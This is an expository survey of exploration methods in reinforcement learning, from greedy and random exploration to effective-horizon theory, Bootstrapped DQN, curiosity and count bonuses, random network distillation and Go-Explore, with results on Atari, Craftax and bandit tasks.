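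The chance that the agent gets stuck on a bad arm falls exponentially as the number of imaginary results grows, but the agent also takes longer to stop choosing bad arms. When Zhou and colleagues balanced these two effects for a fixed number of steps, the rule matched or beat Thompson sampling. The rule is greedy only in form, though, because the imaginary successes are a mild version of the optimism that Even-Dar and Mansour used.

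### When the learner's own errors supply the variation

Neural networks can make a greedy agent vary its behaviour even in an environment that does not vary. In *Depth and nonlinearity induce implicit exploration for RL*, Dauparas, Tomioka and Hofmann (2018) trained a variant of DQN with epsilon set to zero on three small tasks, including the underpowered car on a hill. In five runs on the car task, it learned as well as or slightly better than agents whose epsilon fell gradually from 1 to 0. The results on the other two tasks were similar.

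An agent that used a linear function instead of a network never reached the top of the hill, while one that used a network with one hidden layer solved the task. Dauparas and colleagues suggest that the network succeeded because its starting estimates were optimistic. All rewards in the car task are negative, so starting estimates near zero are too high. After unsuccessful steps near the start, a flexible network can lower its estimates there and leave those for unvisited states high, whereas a linear function tends to lower them everywhere. Optimism can't be the whole explanation, because greedy learning also worked on the pole-balancing task, where rewards are positive.

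Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found a more general source of variation in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. When DQN learns Atari games, the action with the highest Q-value changes in a large fraction of states within a handful of updates. The gambler's estimate for B changes only when the gambler pulls B again, but an update to a network can change its estimates for actions the agent has not tried again. Schaul and colleagues hypothesise that this churn acts as exploration, and that epsilon-greedy's random actions matter much less than people assume.

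Such an agent changes its behavior only because its best guess keeps changing, not to look for information. Its training is still partly random, because the network's starting weights are random and each update uses a random sample of past experience.

### When exploring is learned because it pays

An agent might also learn to seek information because information leads to reward. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one by using its memory of the task so far, without further changes to its weights. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether such an agent explores even when it gets no bonus for exploring.

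Their agent was a language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned by Q-learning to predict the value of each action from a record of recent actions and rewards. It always took the action with the highest predicted value. In the main test, it faced a three-armed bandit that stayed the same for a block of episodes before a new one replaced it. The table gives reward on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is an agent that knows the best arm.

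| Average episodes per block | Epsilon-greedy | Thompson sampling | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 |

The trained agent beat Thompson sampling by more than the margin of error at 30 episodes per block, though it had the advantage of training on bandits of the same kind. At one episode per block, its score was indistinguishable from random choice. The score also depended on memory, falling from 0.704 with 1,024 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads) to −0.052 with 32. In a small grid world with a hidden goal, the agent scored 0.670 with long blocks and the larger memory, and about zero with blocks of one episode.

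Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration emerges if tasks recur and the agent can remember them. The low scores of agents with no memory or no second episode are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Such agents couldn't use information even if they gathered it, so we can't tell from their rewards whether they explored.

Rentschler and Roberts then removed all credit across episodes, so that training rewarded only the current episode. Nothing now favoured gathering information for later, yet the bandit agent surprisingly did about as well as before. In the grid world, the score fell to 0.408. They suggest that the network's predictions vary with the details of its memory, much like the random draws in Thompson sampling. A simpler explanation is that the network learned to predict each arm's average reward sensibly. If these averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best prediction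 is 0.5 for an untried arm and 1/3 for an arm that has failed once. A greedy agent with these predictions leaves a failed arm for an untried one. Rentschler and Roberts did not include such an agent among their baselines, so their test can't show which explanation is right.

The experiment also relied on randomness. All the training data came from actions chosen uniformly at random, so the agent never had to discover informative actions while it was learning. Before each test, Rentschler and Roberts also filled its memory with randomly generated experience. They report that the agent's early choices varied between trials on the same bandit, but each trial started from a different random memory, which could have caused the variation. The experiment shows that a trained agent can act without exploration bonuses or random action choices, but not that it could have learned to do so from its own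 greedy behaviour.

### When exploring costs reward early

An agent that has to generate its own training data can learn not to explore, as Norman and Clune (2023) show in *First-Explore, then Exploit*. One arm of their bandit always gives a reward of 0.5. The others give 0 on average, but some give much more than 0.5. Compared with always playing the first arm, ten exploratory pulls lose about 5 in reward, but finding an arm that gives 1.5 and playing it for the remaining 90 pulls gains 90. An agent at the start of training does not yet return reliably to a good arm, so exploring only lowers its total reward. Training on that total then teaches it not to explore, and without exploring it never learns to return to a good arm.

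Norman and Clune trained RL², a standard meta-reinforcement-learning method, on this problem five times. Four of the runs learned to pull only the sure arm and got a total reward of 50 over 100 pulls. The five runs averaged 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling. When the sure arm gave a reward of 0 instead of 0.5, RL² did well, even though less reward was available.

Norman and Clune's own method, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploit policy learns to earn as much reward as possible in one episode, using what earlier episodes revealed. The explore policy is rewarded only for how well the exploit policy does afterwards, so low or negative rewards in its own episodes don't count against it. After training, Norman and Clune choose how many episodes to explore before switching permanently to the exploit policy. This agent earned 127.7 on the bandit. In a maze where most of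 the goals carried a penalty, it earned 0.47, when the maximum possible was at most 0.64, while RL² learned to spin on the spot and earned nothing.

Researchers have applied similar remedies to language models. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes a search agent whose designers can exempt chosen episodes from reward, so that only the later ones drive learning. Such exemptions have a safety drawback. Norman and Clune warn that penalties for unsafe actions barely affect their explore policy, and give the example of a robot chef that endangers people in the kitchen while experimenting with a new recipe.

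The two sets of results are compatible. In Rentschler and Roberts's bandit, no arm offered a safe reward that the agent would give up by exploring. Their random training data also kept including the results of exploration whatever the agent currently preferred, which may have kept it from getting stuck as RL² did. Neither experiment tests this directly.

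## When is trying actions at random enough, and when does it fail?

Most deep reinforcement learning uses neither optimism nor learned exploration. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) point out in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* that many of the field's successes, from Atari games to data-centre cooling, relied on epsilon-greedy or similarly simple random choices. This is puzzling because such choices seem hopeless on some simple tasks.

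### The combination lock

Suppose an agent faces a lock that takes a sequence of T actions, with A options at each step. One sequence opens the lock and gives a reward of 1. Every other sequence gives 0, even if only one action is wrong. There are A^T possible sequences. With two options and 20 steps, that is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so an agent acting at random opens the lock in about one episode in a million. With 40 steps, it does so in about one in a trillion.

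Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They count the steps that an algorithm needs for at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Their theorem covers deterministic tasks, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. One algorithm can solve every such task within

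T × ⌈A^T / 2⌉ steps,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For any algorithm, there is also some task that takes at least T × (⌈A^T / 2⌉ − 1) steps. For the 20-step lock, both figures are about 10.5 million. An agent reaches this limit by working through the sequences in order. Random guessing takes about 14.5 million steps because it sometimes repeats a failed sequence, so an orderly search is only modestly faster.

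Order helps far more if the agent can see its progress. Suppose a display shows how many actions have been right so far and goes blank after the first mistake. The lock then has 21 states. R-MAX, which plans routes to untried actions, needs at most 21 × 2 × 20 = 840 steps (the number of states times A times T). An agent that acts at random gains nothing from the display until it has opened the lock once, so it still needs millions of steps.

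### Why most benchmark tasks are easier

To find out why random exploration works so often, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The tasks last between 10 and 200 steps, and some are shortened versions of the originals. For each task, the researchers used a program to list every state and the result of every action, then calculated exact Q-values.

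They then looked at the Q-values of a policy that always acts at random. Each Q-value is the expected total reward from taking one chosen action and acting at random from then on. In about two-thirds of the tasks, always taking the action with the highest of these Q-values is an optimal policy. The table shows how this property relates to whether PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps.

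| Is it optimal to be greedy on the random policy's Q-values? | PPO solved the task | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (104 tasks) | 80 | 24 |
| No (51 tasks) | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks with the property and 29% of those without it.

A two-step task shows how the property can fail. Going left gives a reward of 0.6. Going right leads to a second choice, where one action gives 1 and the other gives 0. An agent that chooses at random after going right gets 0.5 on average, so the random policy's Q-values favour left, although right can give 1. If left gave only 0.4, they would correctly favour right. Looking one step further ahead also solves the problem, because the agent then values right by its best continuation instead of the average.

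The property alone does not make a task easy. The combination lock has it, because an agent that acts at random after the correct first action has a tiny chance of success, while after the wrong one it has none. The task is still hard because such a small difference is difficult to measure.

### GORP and the effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues combine lookahead and measurement in a simple algorithm called GORP, for "greedy over random policy". It has two settings: k, the number of steps over which it tries every combination of actions, and m, the number of times it tries each combination. It builds a policy one step at a time:

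1. Starting from the state reached by the actions chosen so far, list all A^k sequences of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, run m episodes that repeat the actions chosen so far, take the k listed actions and then act at random to the end.
3. Average the total reward for each sequence.
4. Keep the first action of the best sequence, and move on to the next step.

The algorithm does this for each of the T steps, and every episode is T steps long, so it uses T² × A^k × m steps in total. Laidlaw and colleagues define the *effective horizon* as

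H = k + log_A m,

with m just large enough for at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, and k chosen to make H as small as possible. The total is then T² × A^H. Since H is in the exponent, it matters far more than the length of the task.

In the 20-step lock, the correct first action followed by random ones succeeds once in 2¹⁹ tries. With k = 1, GORP therefore needs an m of around half a million, which makes H about 20, the full length of the task. If the lock instead gave a reward of 1 for each correct action up to the first mistake, trying each action once would be enough to identify the correct one, so H would be 1 and GORP would need 20² × 2 = 800 steps. It would need no more if the lock gave the sum of these rewards at the end, because GORP uses only totals. The original lock is therefore hard because it gives no partial credit, not because its reward is delayed.

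Real games fall between these extremes. Laidlaw and colleagues show that H is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions. The worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps, but PPO and DQN each solved the task in fewer than 1.5 million steps.

The table compares the number of steps that PPO and DQN actually needed on the BRIDGE tasks with several theoretical estimates. The values are rank correlations, where 1 would mean that an estimate put the tasks in exactly the right order of difficulty.

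| Estimate | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| States × actions × steps | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Steps needed by the other algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The effective horizon thus ranks the tasks about as well as the results of PPO or DQN predict the other's. It also predicted with 86% accuracy whether each algorithm would solve a task at all.

These correlations are good evidence that tasks are easy for PPO and DQN when a few steps of lookahead and a moderate number of random trials would reveal the best action. They do not show that either algorithm works like GORP internally. They also do not show that directed exploration is unnecessary, because neither algorithm explored strategically in these runs. The 36 tasks in the bottom right of the first table may be the ones where it would help. Benchmark designers tend to choose games that people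 can learn, so BRIDGE probably contains fewer locks than a random sample of tasks would.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the measure on the same tasks in which they had first noticed the property. In a more independent test, they added intermediate rewards to the MiniGrid tasks and compared the predicted change in difficulty with the actual change. The correlation was only 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The measure is of little use for planning a new project, because calculating it requires a complete map of the task.

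### When actions have uncertain results

GORP works only in deterministic tasks, since it learns a fixed list of actions and has to return to exactly the same state many times. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replace its averages with predictions from a neural network. Their algorithm, SQIRL, also learns one step at a time:

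1. It runs m episodes, following the policy learned so far for the earlier steps and acting at random afterwards.
2. It trains a network on these episodes to predict the total reward that follows each action in each state when the rest is random.
3. If k is more than 1, it works backwards k − 1 times, training the network on each action's reward plus the best predicted value in the next state.
4. For the current step, it fixes the rule of taking the action with the highest prediction.

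The network lets the agent apply what it learned in one state to similar ones, so it never has to see the same state twice.

To test this, the researchers made the BRIDGE tasks unpredictable by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values earned at least 95% of the best possible return. PPO solved 96 of the 155 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed to solve. The comparison favors SQIRL, because the researchers searched for the best k and m separately for each task but tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. Still, tuning could not have helped if random episodes had contained too little information to find a good policy.

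### Why independent random steps travel poorly

Epsilon-greedy explores less of a task than its number of random steps suggests, because it chooses each one independently. An agent that steps left or right at random in a corridor is typically about 10 steps from where it started after 100 steps, and it needs around 10,000 to get 100 steps away. Between random steps, epsilon-greedy also takes the action that looks best, which tends to return the agent to its usual route. With epsilon at 0.1 and four directions, the chance that the next five steps are all random and all go in one particular direction is (0.1 / 4)⁵, or about one in 100 million.

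Dabney and colleagues give the example of an open grid in which the agent starts at the top and its greedy policy goes straight down. Even when the agent acts at random half the time (epsilon of 0.5), it hardly ever leaves a narrow band around that path. When every step is random, it still takes a long time to reach the bottom corners.

Their remedy is that whenever ordinary epsilon-greedy would take a single random step, the agent picks a random action and repeats it for a random number of steps. Durations that are usually short but occasionally very long worked particularly well, a pattern taken from models of how animals forage. Suppose the chance of repeating for n steps is proportional to 1/n². The probability of starting a run of at least five steps in the chosen direction is then about one in 300, compared with one in 100 million for five independent steps. Part of this gain comes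 from exploring more, since the agent also spends more of its time on random actions. As long as single steps remain possible, the agent can still reach everything that ordinary epsilon-greedy can.

Long repeats suit an open grid better than a delicate task. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares this method with its own, in which the length of a repeat depends on how new the state is to the agent.

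 The fixed distribution of durations did poorly on complex tasks, especially those involving contact between objects, and the adaptive method did better.

Robots have a similar problem with continuous actions such as the force applied by a motor. If the agent adds fresh noise to the force a hundred times a second, the pushes largely cancel out and the arm trembles in place. *Time-correlated noise* avoids this by making each disturbance resemble the one before:

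new noise = ρ × old noise + √(1 − ρ²) × fresh noise.

With ρ at 0.9, the noise at any one moment is as large as independent noise, but its total push over a long period is typically more than four times as large. The best-known version is Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise. The right ρ depends on the machine, because noise that changes too slowly can keep pushing an arm against its limit.

### Keeping one random choice for a whole episode

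Repeating an action isn't enough if the route to a reward has turns in it. An agent can instead pick a whole policy at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) do this by giving DQN ten sets of outputs, or "heads", each with its own estimates of the Q-values. The heads share most of the network but start with different random weights. The agent picks one head for each episode and always takes the action with the highest Q-value under that head. This is a form of Thompson sampling in which the agent draws a whole set of Q-values and keeps it for many steps.

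Osband and colleagues tested this on a chain of N states. The agent starts near the left end, where there is a small reward, while a much larger one is at the far right. An episode lasts N + 9 steps, enough to walk to the right end and collect the maximum total of 10. They counted the task as learned once the agent had earned this total in 100 episodes. For any method that does not plan its exploration over several steps, they give a lower limit on the expected number of episodes:

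99 + 2^(N − 11).

That is 611 episodes for a chain of 20 states, about 524,000 for 30 and over 500 million for 40.

Each algorithm ran for 2,000 episodes, three times at each chain length. Only bootstrapped DQN still performed well as the chains got longer. Two other agents had the same ten-headed network, but one picked a new head at every step and the other combined the heads into a single policy. Neither kept up, so having several estimates wasn't enough, and the agent also had to commit to one of them. However, the chain is a toy problem built to show this difference, and it gives little evidence of how often real tasks need such commitment.

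Suppose an agent using Bootstrapped DQN has reached the tenth state of the chain but never gone right from there. If one head happens to have a high estimate for going right, Q-learning passes that high value back along the chain. When the agent next picks that head, it walks to the tenth state and goes right. No head therefore has to prefer "right" in every state from the start, which would be very unlikely. The head's high estimate resembles the optimism of R-MAX, but it comes from chance differences between heads, so the method can fail if the heads become too similar. Osband and colleagues warn that random starting weights will not provide enough variety in some problems.

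*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) generalizes this principle. The agent draws its value estimates from an approximate range of values that are plausible given its data.

On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores 30% faster than DQN on average, but its best scores were roughly the same. Osband and colleagues suggest that random steps do well in many of these games because small rewards always lie on the way to larger ones. They note that such exploration would be hopeless in a game that gave a small immediate reward for dying. This fits the BRIDGE results, where random trials usually indicated the best action. Dabney and colleagues cite tests in which some sophisticated exploration methods did much worse than epsilon-greedy outside the few games known to be hard to explore.

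### How far more data can go

Faster simulators have made it practical to train for billions of steps, which gives random exploration many more chances to succeed. Craftax, a survival game with 67 achievements, is a demanding test. The player gathers materials, makes tools and armour, and descends through a dungeon to a final boss. According to the Craftax website, even one of the game's authors needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run for the first time.

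*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes an agent that earned 71% of the maximum return and reached the sixth level of the dungeon. Cornelisse trained it from scratch with PPO for 20 billion steps, equal to 200,000 episodes of 100,000 steps each. The network had 14 million parameters and a memory of earlier observations.

To measure how hard the game is to explore, Cornelisse ran an untrained network, which acts almost at random, for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps. It unlocked 14 of the 67 achievements at least once, placing a stone in about 1% of episodes and entering the dungeon in 0.4%. The trained agent could get much further because each achievement gives a reward, and learning one can bring others within reach, which Cornelisse calls *reachability*.

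Such stepping stones can greatly reduce the number of tries an agent needs. Suppose a game has ten stages, and an agent that has mastered one stage has a 1-in-250 chance of reaching the next by luck on each try. If every stage gives a reward, the agent can learn them one at a time, which takes about 250 tries per stage, or 2,500 in all, plus the time it takes to learn. If only the last stage gave a reward, the chance of reaching it by luck would be one in 250¹⁰, or about one in 10²⁴.

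The Craftax score alone doesn't show how much of the success came from better exploration. More steps also give the agent more time to learn from rewards it has already found, and an agent can stop improving for reasons unrelated to exploration. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) shows that PPO can stall because each update changes the policy too much based on too little data, so the policy keeps moving around a good solution without settling on it.

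In a simulated walking task, researchers restricted how far each update could move the policy of agents that had stalled. The agents began learning again at once, without any new exploration method. When the researchers loosened the restriction on agents that were doing well, performance fell to the level at which the others had stalled. They then trained PPO on more than a million parallel copies of Kinetix, a varied set of physics puzzles. Agents with standard settings stalled before ten billion steps, but this one kept improving up to a trillion. Running more copies also produces a larger batch of data, which contains more rare successes, so the Kinetix result may reflect both better updates and better exploration.

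Network design can also matter. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour* describes experiments in which deepening networks, up to 1,024 layers, improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. A simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself towards its goal, one with 16 layers walked upright, and one with 256 vaulted over walls. These agents learned to recognise which moves belong to a path that reaches the goal, so they learned more from each attempt than they would have from the final reward alone.

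Collecting large amounts of data is practical only where steps are quick. On Craftax-Classic, an easier version of Craftax, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) report that PPO averaged 90% of the best possible reward after a billion steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* describes an agent that learned a model of the game and reached 69.66% of the best possible reward after a million steps, compared with 65.0% for human players. A robot that takes ten actions a second would need a little over a day for a million steps and more than three years for a billion.

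Even when steps take little compute, random actions are unlikely to solve a long task that has no intermediate rewards. By the worst-case formula, the 20 billion steps of the Craftax run would be enough to solve a lock about 30 steps long with two options at each step. A thousand times as many steps would extend that length to only about 39.

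## How can an agent search when no reward has yet appeared?

A combination lock that gives no partial credit defeats even billions of random actions, because the agent has nothing to learn from until the lock opens. One remedy is an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus that the agent calculates for itself, usually for reaching something new or surprising. The agent then learns from

total reward = task reward + β × bonus,

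where β sets the weight of the bonus. Ordinary methods such as DQN and PPO can maximise this sum, and the bonus gives them feedback long before the task does.

Researchers have tested many of these bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in a maze of rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to a door. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a random agent picks up the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. The first level has 24 rooms, and an average human player scores 4,753 points in the game.

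### Counting visits

The simplest bonus rewards the agent for going where it has seldom been. If N(s) is the number of visits to state s, a common choice is

bonus = 1 / √N(s),

which falls to a tenth of its first value after 100 visits. UCB1 uses a similar term, but only to score the arm it is about to pull. Here the bonus is part of the reward, so it also raises the Q-values of states on the way. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a bonus of 1 in a room 50 steps away is worth about 0.6 at the start. That can draw the agent through rooms where it has nothing left to learn.

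Counting breaks down when states are images. Almost every screen of a game differs from earlier ones in some detail, so nearly every count is zero and everything looks equally new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solve this with a *pseudo-count*, which gives an image partial credit for similar images:

1. A density model, which estimates how likely each image is, gives the current image a probability ρ.
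2. The model trains on the image once and gives it a new probability ρ′.
3. The agent works out what count would explain the increase. If the image had occurred N̂ times among n̂, then ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1), so

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If ρ is 0.010 and ρ′ is 0.012, the pseudo-count N̂ is 0.010 × 0.988 / 0.002, or about 5, even if the agent has never seen this exact image. With β at 0.05, Bellemare and colleagues' weighted bonus was 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for an image with a pseudo-count of 0 and about 0.05 for one with a pseudo-count of 1.

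In Montezuma's Revenge, a DQN agent with this bonus visited 15 rooms in 50 million frames, compared with two for an agent without it. Its average score reached 3,439 after 100 million frames, at a time when most published agents scored close to zero. The learning method also affected the score. A3C, a policy-gradient method, averaged at most 1,127 with a bonus of the same form, after twice as many frames.

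### Rewarding surprise

Curiosity bonuses reward surprise instead of rarity. The agent predicts what its action will do, and the bonus is the size of its error. Predicting every pixel works badly, because an agent watching leaves in the wind would be surprised for ever by something that has no bearing on its task. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore predict only a summary of the image:

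1. A network turns each image s into a list of numbers φ(s), called its features.
2. An inverse model compares the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. Training on this guess makes the features keep what the agent can affect, with no incentive to keep anything else.
3. A forward model predicts the next features from the current ones and the action.
4. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction, with a scaling factor η:

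bonus = (η / 2) × ‖predicted φ(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

One test of curiosity used a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. From a starting point 270 steps away, A3C alone failed, while A3C with curiosity learned to find the vest every time. From 350 steps away, the curious agent, which predicted learned features, succeeded in about two-thirds of runs, and a version that predicted pixels never did. White noise over 40% of the image badly hurt the pixel version but not the one with learned features.

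A curious agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. with no task reward. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying returned it to scenes it could already predict. It got no further than a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent had never seen the far side, so no bonus could guide it there. A bonus can break a long search into shorter ones, but the agent must still make each new discovery by luck or by generalising from what it knows.

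### The noisy television

Like Griesbach and D'Eramo's deterministic agent, an agent with a curiosity bonus keeps seeking out chance events when it has nothing left to learn from them. A coin toss keeps earning the bonus however often the agent sees it, whereas a new corridor loses its bonus as it becomes familiar. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*, after an imagined agent that stops exploring to watch a screen full of static.

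In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put such a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Without the television, PPO alone never found the goal, while PPO with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. With the television, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Pathak and colleagues' features offered little protection because they leave out noise that the agent cannot affect, and this agent was changing the channel itself.

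The problem can also arise without a television. Standard Atari tests occasionally repeat the agent's previous action. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a prediction-error bonus walked back and forth between two rooms because these repeats kept it from predicting which room its next step would leave it in. It scored 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

An old reply is to reward *learning progress*, the fall in prediction error from one experience to the next. A fair coin gives no progress, so it earns no bonus once the agent has learned the odds. Burda and colleagues note that such methods tend to need too much computation for large problems. Their own method, *random network distillation*, changes what the agent has to predict:

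1. Create a network f with random weights and never train it.
2. Train a second network, f̂, to reproduce f's output on the images the agent sees.
3. Use the squared difference as the bonus:

bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The output of f is arbitrary but always the same for the same image, so f̂ has a deterministic target. The prediction error of f̂ is usually large for images unlike those in the training data, so it serves as a measure of novelty. An agent watching a television with thirty still pictures would stop receiving a bonus once f̂ had learned them all. White noise is harder, because every picture is new and f̂ has to generalise across them.

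Burda and colleagues also counted the novelty expected after "game over" when valuing an action, so that the agent would risk a dangerous jump to reach a new room. They did not count future game points this way, because the agent could then have repeatedly collected an easy early reward and died on purpose to start again. The table shows average scores after about two billion frames.

| Game | PPO, no bonus | Prediction-error bonus | Random network distillation | Average human |
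|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Distillation helped a lot in three games and little or not at all in the others. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, it rarely got the agent through the first level. That level has four keys and six doors, and the agent must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors for an immediate reward. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the reward the agent gave up. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) later replaced the target's fixed output with samples from a normal distribution to make bonuses more consistent across states.

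### Spreading visits evenly

An agent can also aim for an even spread of visits. If d(s) is the share of its time that it spends in state s, the *state entropy* is

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s).

An agent that spends 70% of its time in one of four rooms and 10% in each of the other three has a state entropy of about 1.36 bits. Spending equal time in all four gives the maximum, 2 bits.

State entropy uses the same formula as policy entropy, with places instead of actions, but either can be high when the other is low. An agent that moves randomly near its starting point has high policy entropy and low state entropy, while one that follows a fixed tour of every room has zero policy entropy and high state entropy.

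In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2019) maximise state entropy by building a collection of policies. They estimate how often the collection visits each state, reward rare states more, train a new policy on those rewards, and add it to the collection. The agent then picks one policy at random for each episode. The random choice helps because a single deterministic policy always takes the same branch of a one-way fork. For images, later methods treat a state as rare if it is far from its nearest neighbours among stored states. Each frame of static can still count as a new state unless the features ignore the noise.

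### Returning before exploring

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier methods failed mainly because agents could not get back to the edge of what they knew. One of the two ways they describe this happening is *detachment*. For example, an agent explores part of a corridor on its left, then is drawn to one on its right and loses track of the first. It has already used up the exploration bonus near the left corridor's entrance, so nothing leads it back to the unexplored far end.

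*Derailment* happens when the agent's exploratory actions take it off the route. Suppose the edge is 100 steps away and exploration has a 5% chance of making the attempt fail at each step. The agent will reach the edge in 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its attempts.

Their method, Go-Explore, separates the journey from the search:

1. Keep an archive of places reached, with the best known route to each. Screens that look alike after shrinking count as one place, called a cell.
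2. Pick a cell by chance, with better odds for promising ones.
3. Return to it without exploring on the way. In a simulator, the program can simply load a saved state.
4. Explore from there with random actions.
5. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace a stored route if the new one is shorter or scores higher.

A memorised list of actions fails as soon as something unexpected happens. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore used the best routes as demonstrations to train a policy in games with random disturbances. The policy averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where the previous best under the same conditions was 11,618. In Pitfall, it averaged 6,954 points, while earlier methods had scored nothing under those conditions.

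The search step used only random actions, which do very badly in these games when the agent starts from the beginning each time. Most of the gain must therefore have come from remembering places and returning to them. Access to a simulator was not enough by itself. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first pre-print on the method, notes that UCT, a standard planning algorithm that also uses a simulator, scores zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

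A closer comparison comes from a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for success. An agent with a count bonus over the same cells as Go-Explore found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's search used. It never learned to grasp the object reliably, so it could not return to the states from which a shelf was within reach. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, and the policies trained on those routes succeeded in 99% of trials.

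The comparison favours Go-Explore in one respect, because it can load a saved state instead of learning how to return to it. A physical robot cannot load a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns by following a learned policy, which made exploration more efficient. Defining cells by the agent's position, room, level and keys, instead of by shrunken images, raised the average score in Montezuma's Revenge about fortyfold.

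### Agent57 and what followed

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It learns a family of policies that give novelty different weights, from zero to large, and a bandit algorithm chooses which policy to run in each episode. Its novelty bonus combines random network distillation with a measure of how far a state is from others in the same episode.

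| Year | Method | Average score in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | DQN with pseudo-counts | 3,439 |
| 2018 | Random network distillation | 8,152 |
| 2020 | Agent57 | about 9,350 |
| 2020 | Go-Explore with shrunken images | 43,791 |
| 2020 | Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 |

These scores show the history, but they are not a fair comparison because training lengths differed, only Go-Explore loaded saved states, and Agent57 played a more predictable version of the games. The last score exceeds the human record of 1.2 million.

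Montezuma's Revenge has since lost much of its value as a test. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x Faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reached the human benchmark on all 57 games with about 1/200 of the experience Agent57 needed. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) applied the archive method to text-based and other tasks, and used a large pretrained model to judge which states were worth returning to.

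### Do bonuses help in other tasks?

High scores in Montezuma's Revenge can overstate how well an exploration method works in other games. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) added several bonuses, including pseudo-counts, curiosity and random network distillation, to the same improved version of DQN. The bonuses raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge but gave no meaningful gain over epsilon-greedy across the other games that are hard to explore. In games that are easy to explore, the methods that did best in Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than epsilon-greedy, even after tuning on the easy games. Training for a billion frames instead of 200 million did not help on the hard games either. Taïga and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent progress came from changes to the networks and learning methods.

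Bellemare and colleagues' results were mixed. A3C failed to do much better than random play in 15 of 60 games without their bonus and in 10 with it. But of the three agents they compared, A3C without the bonus had the top score in 26 games and A3C with it in 24. The bonus raised the score in Zaxxon from 121 to 7,956 but cut it in H.E.R.O. from 32,613 to 15,077. Matthews and colleagues later found that exploration bonuses did not lead to material progress on Craftax.

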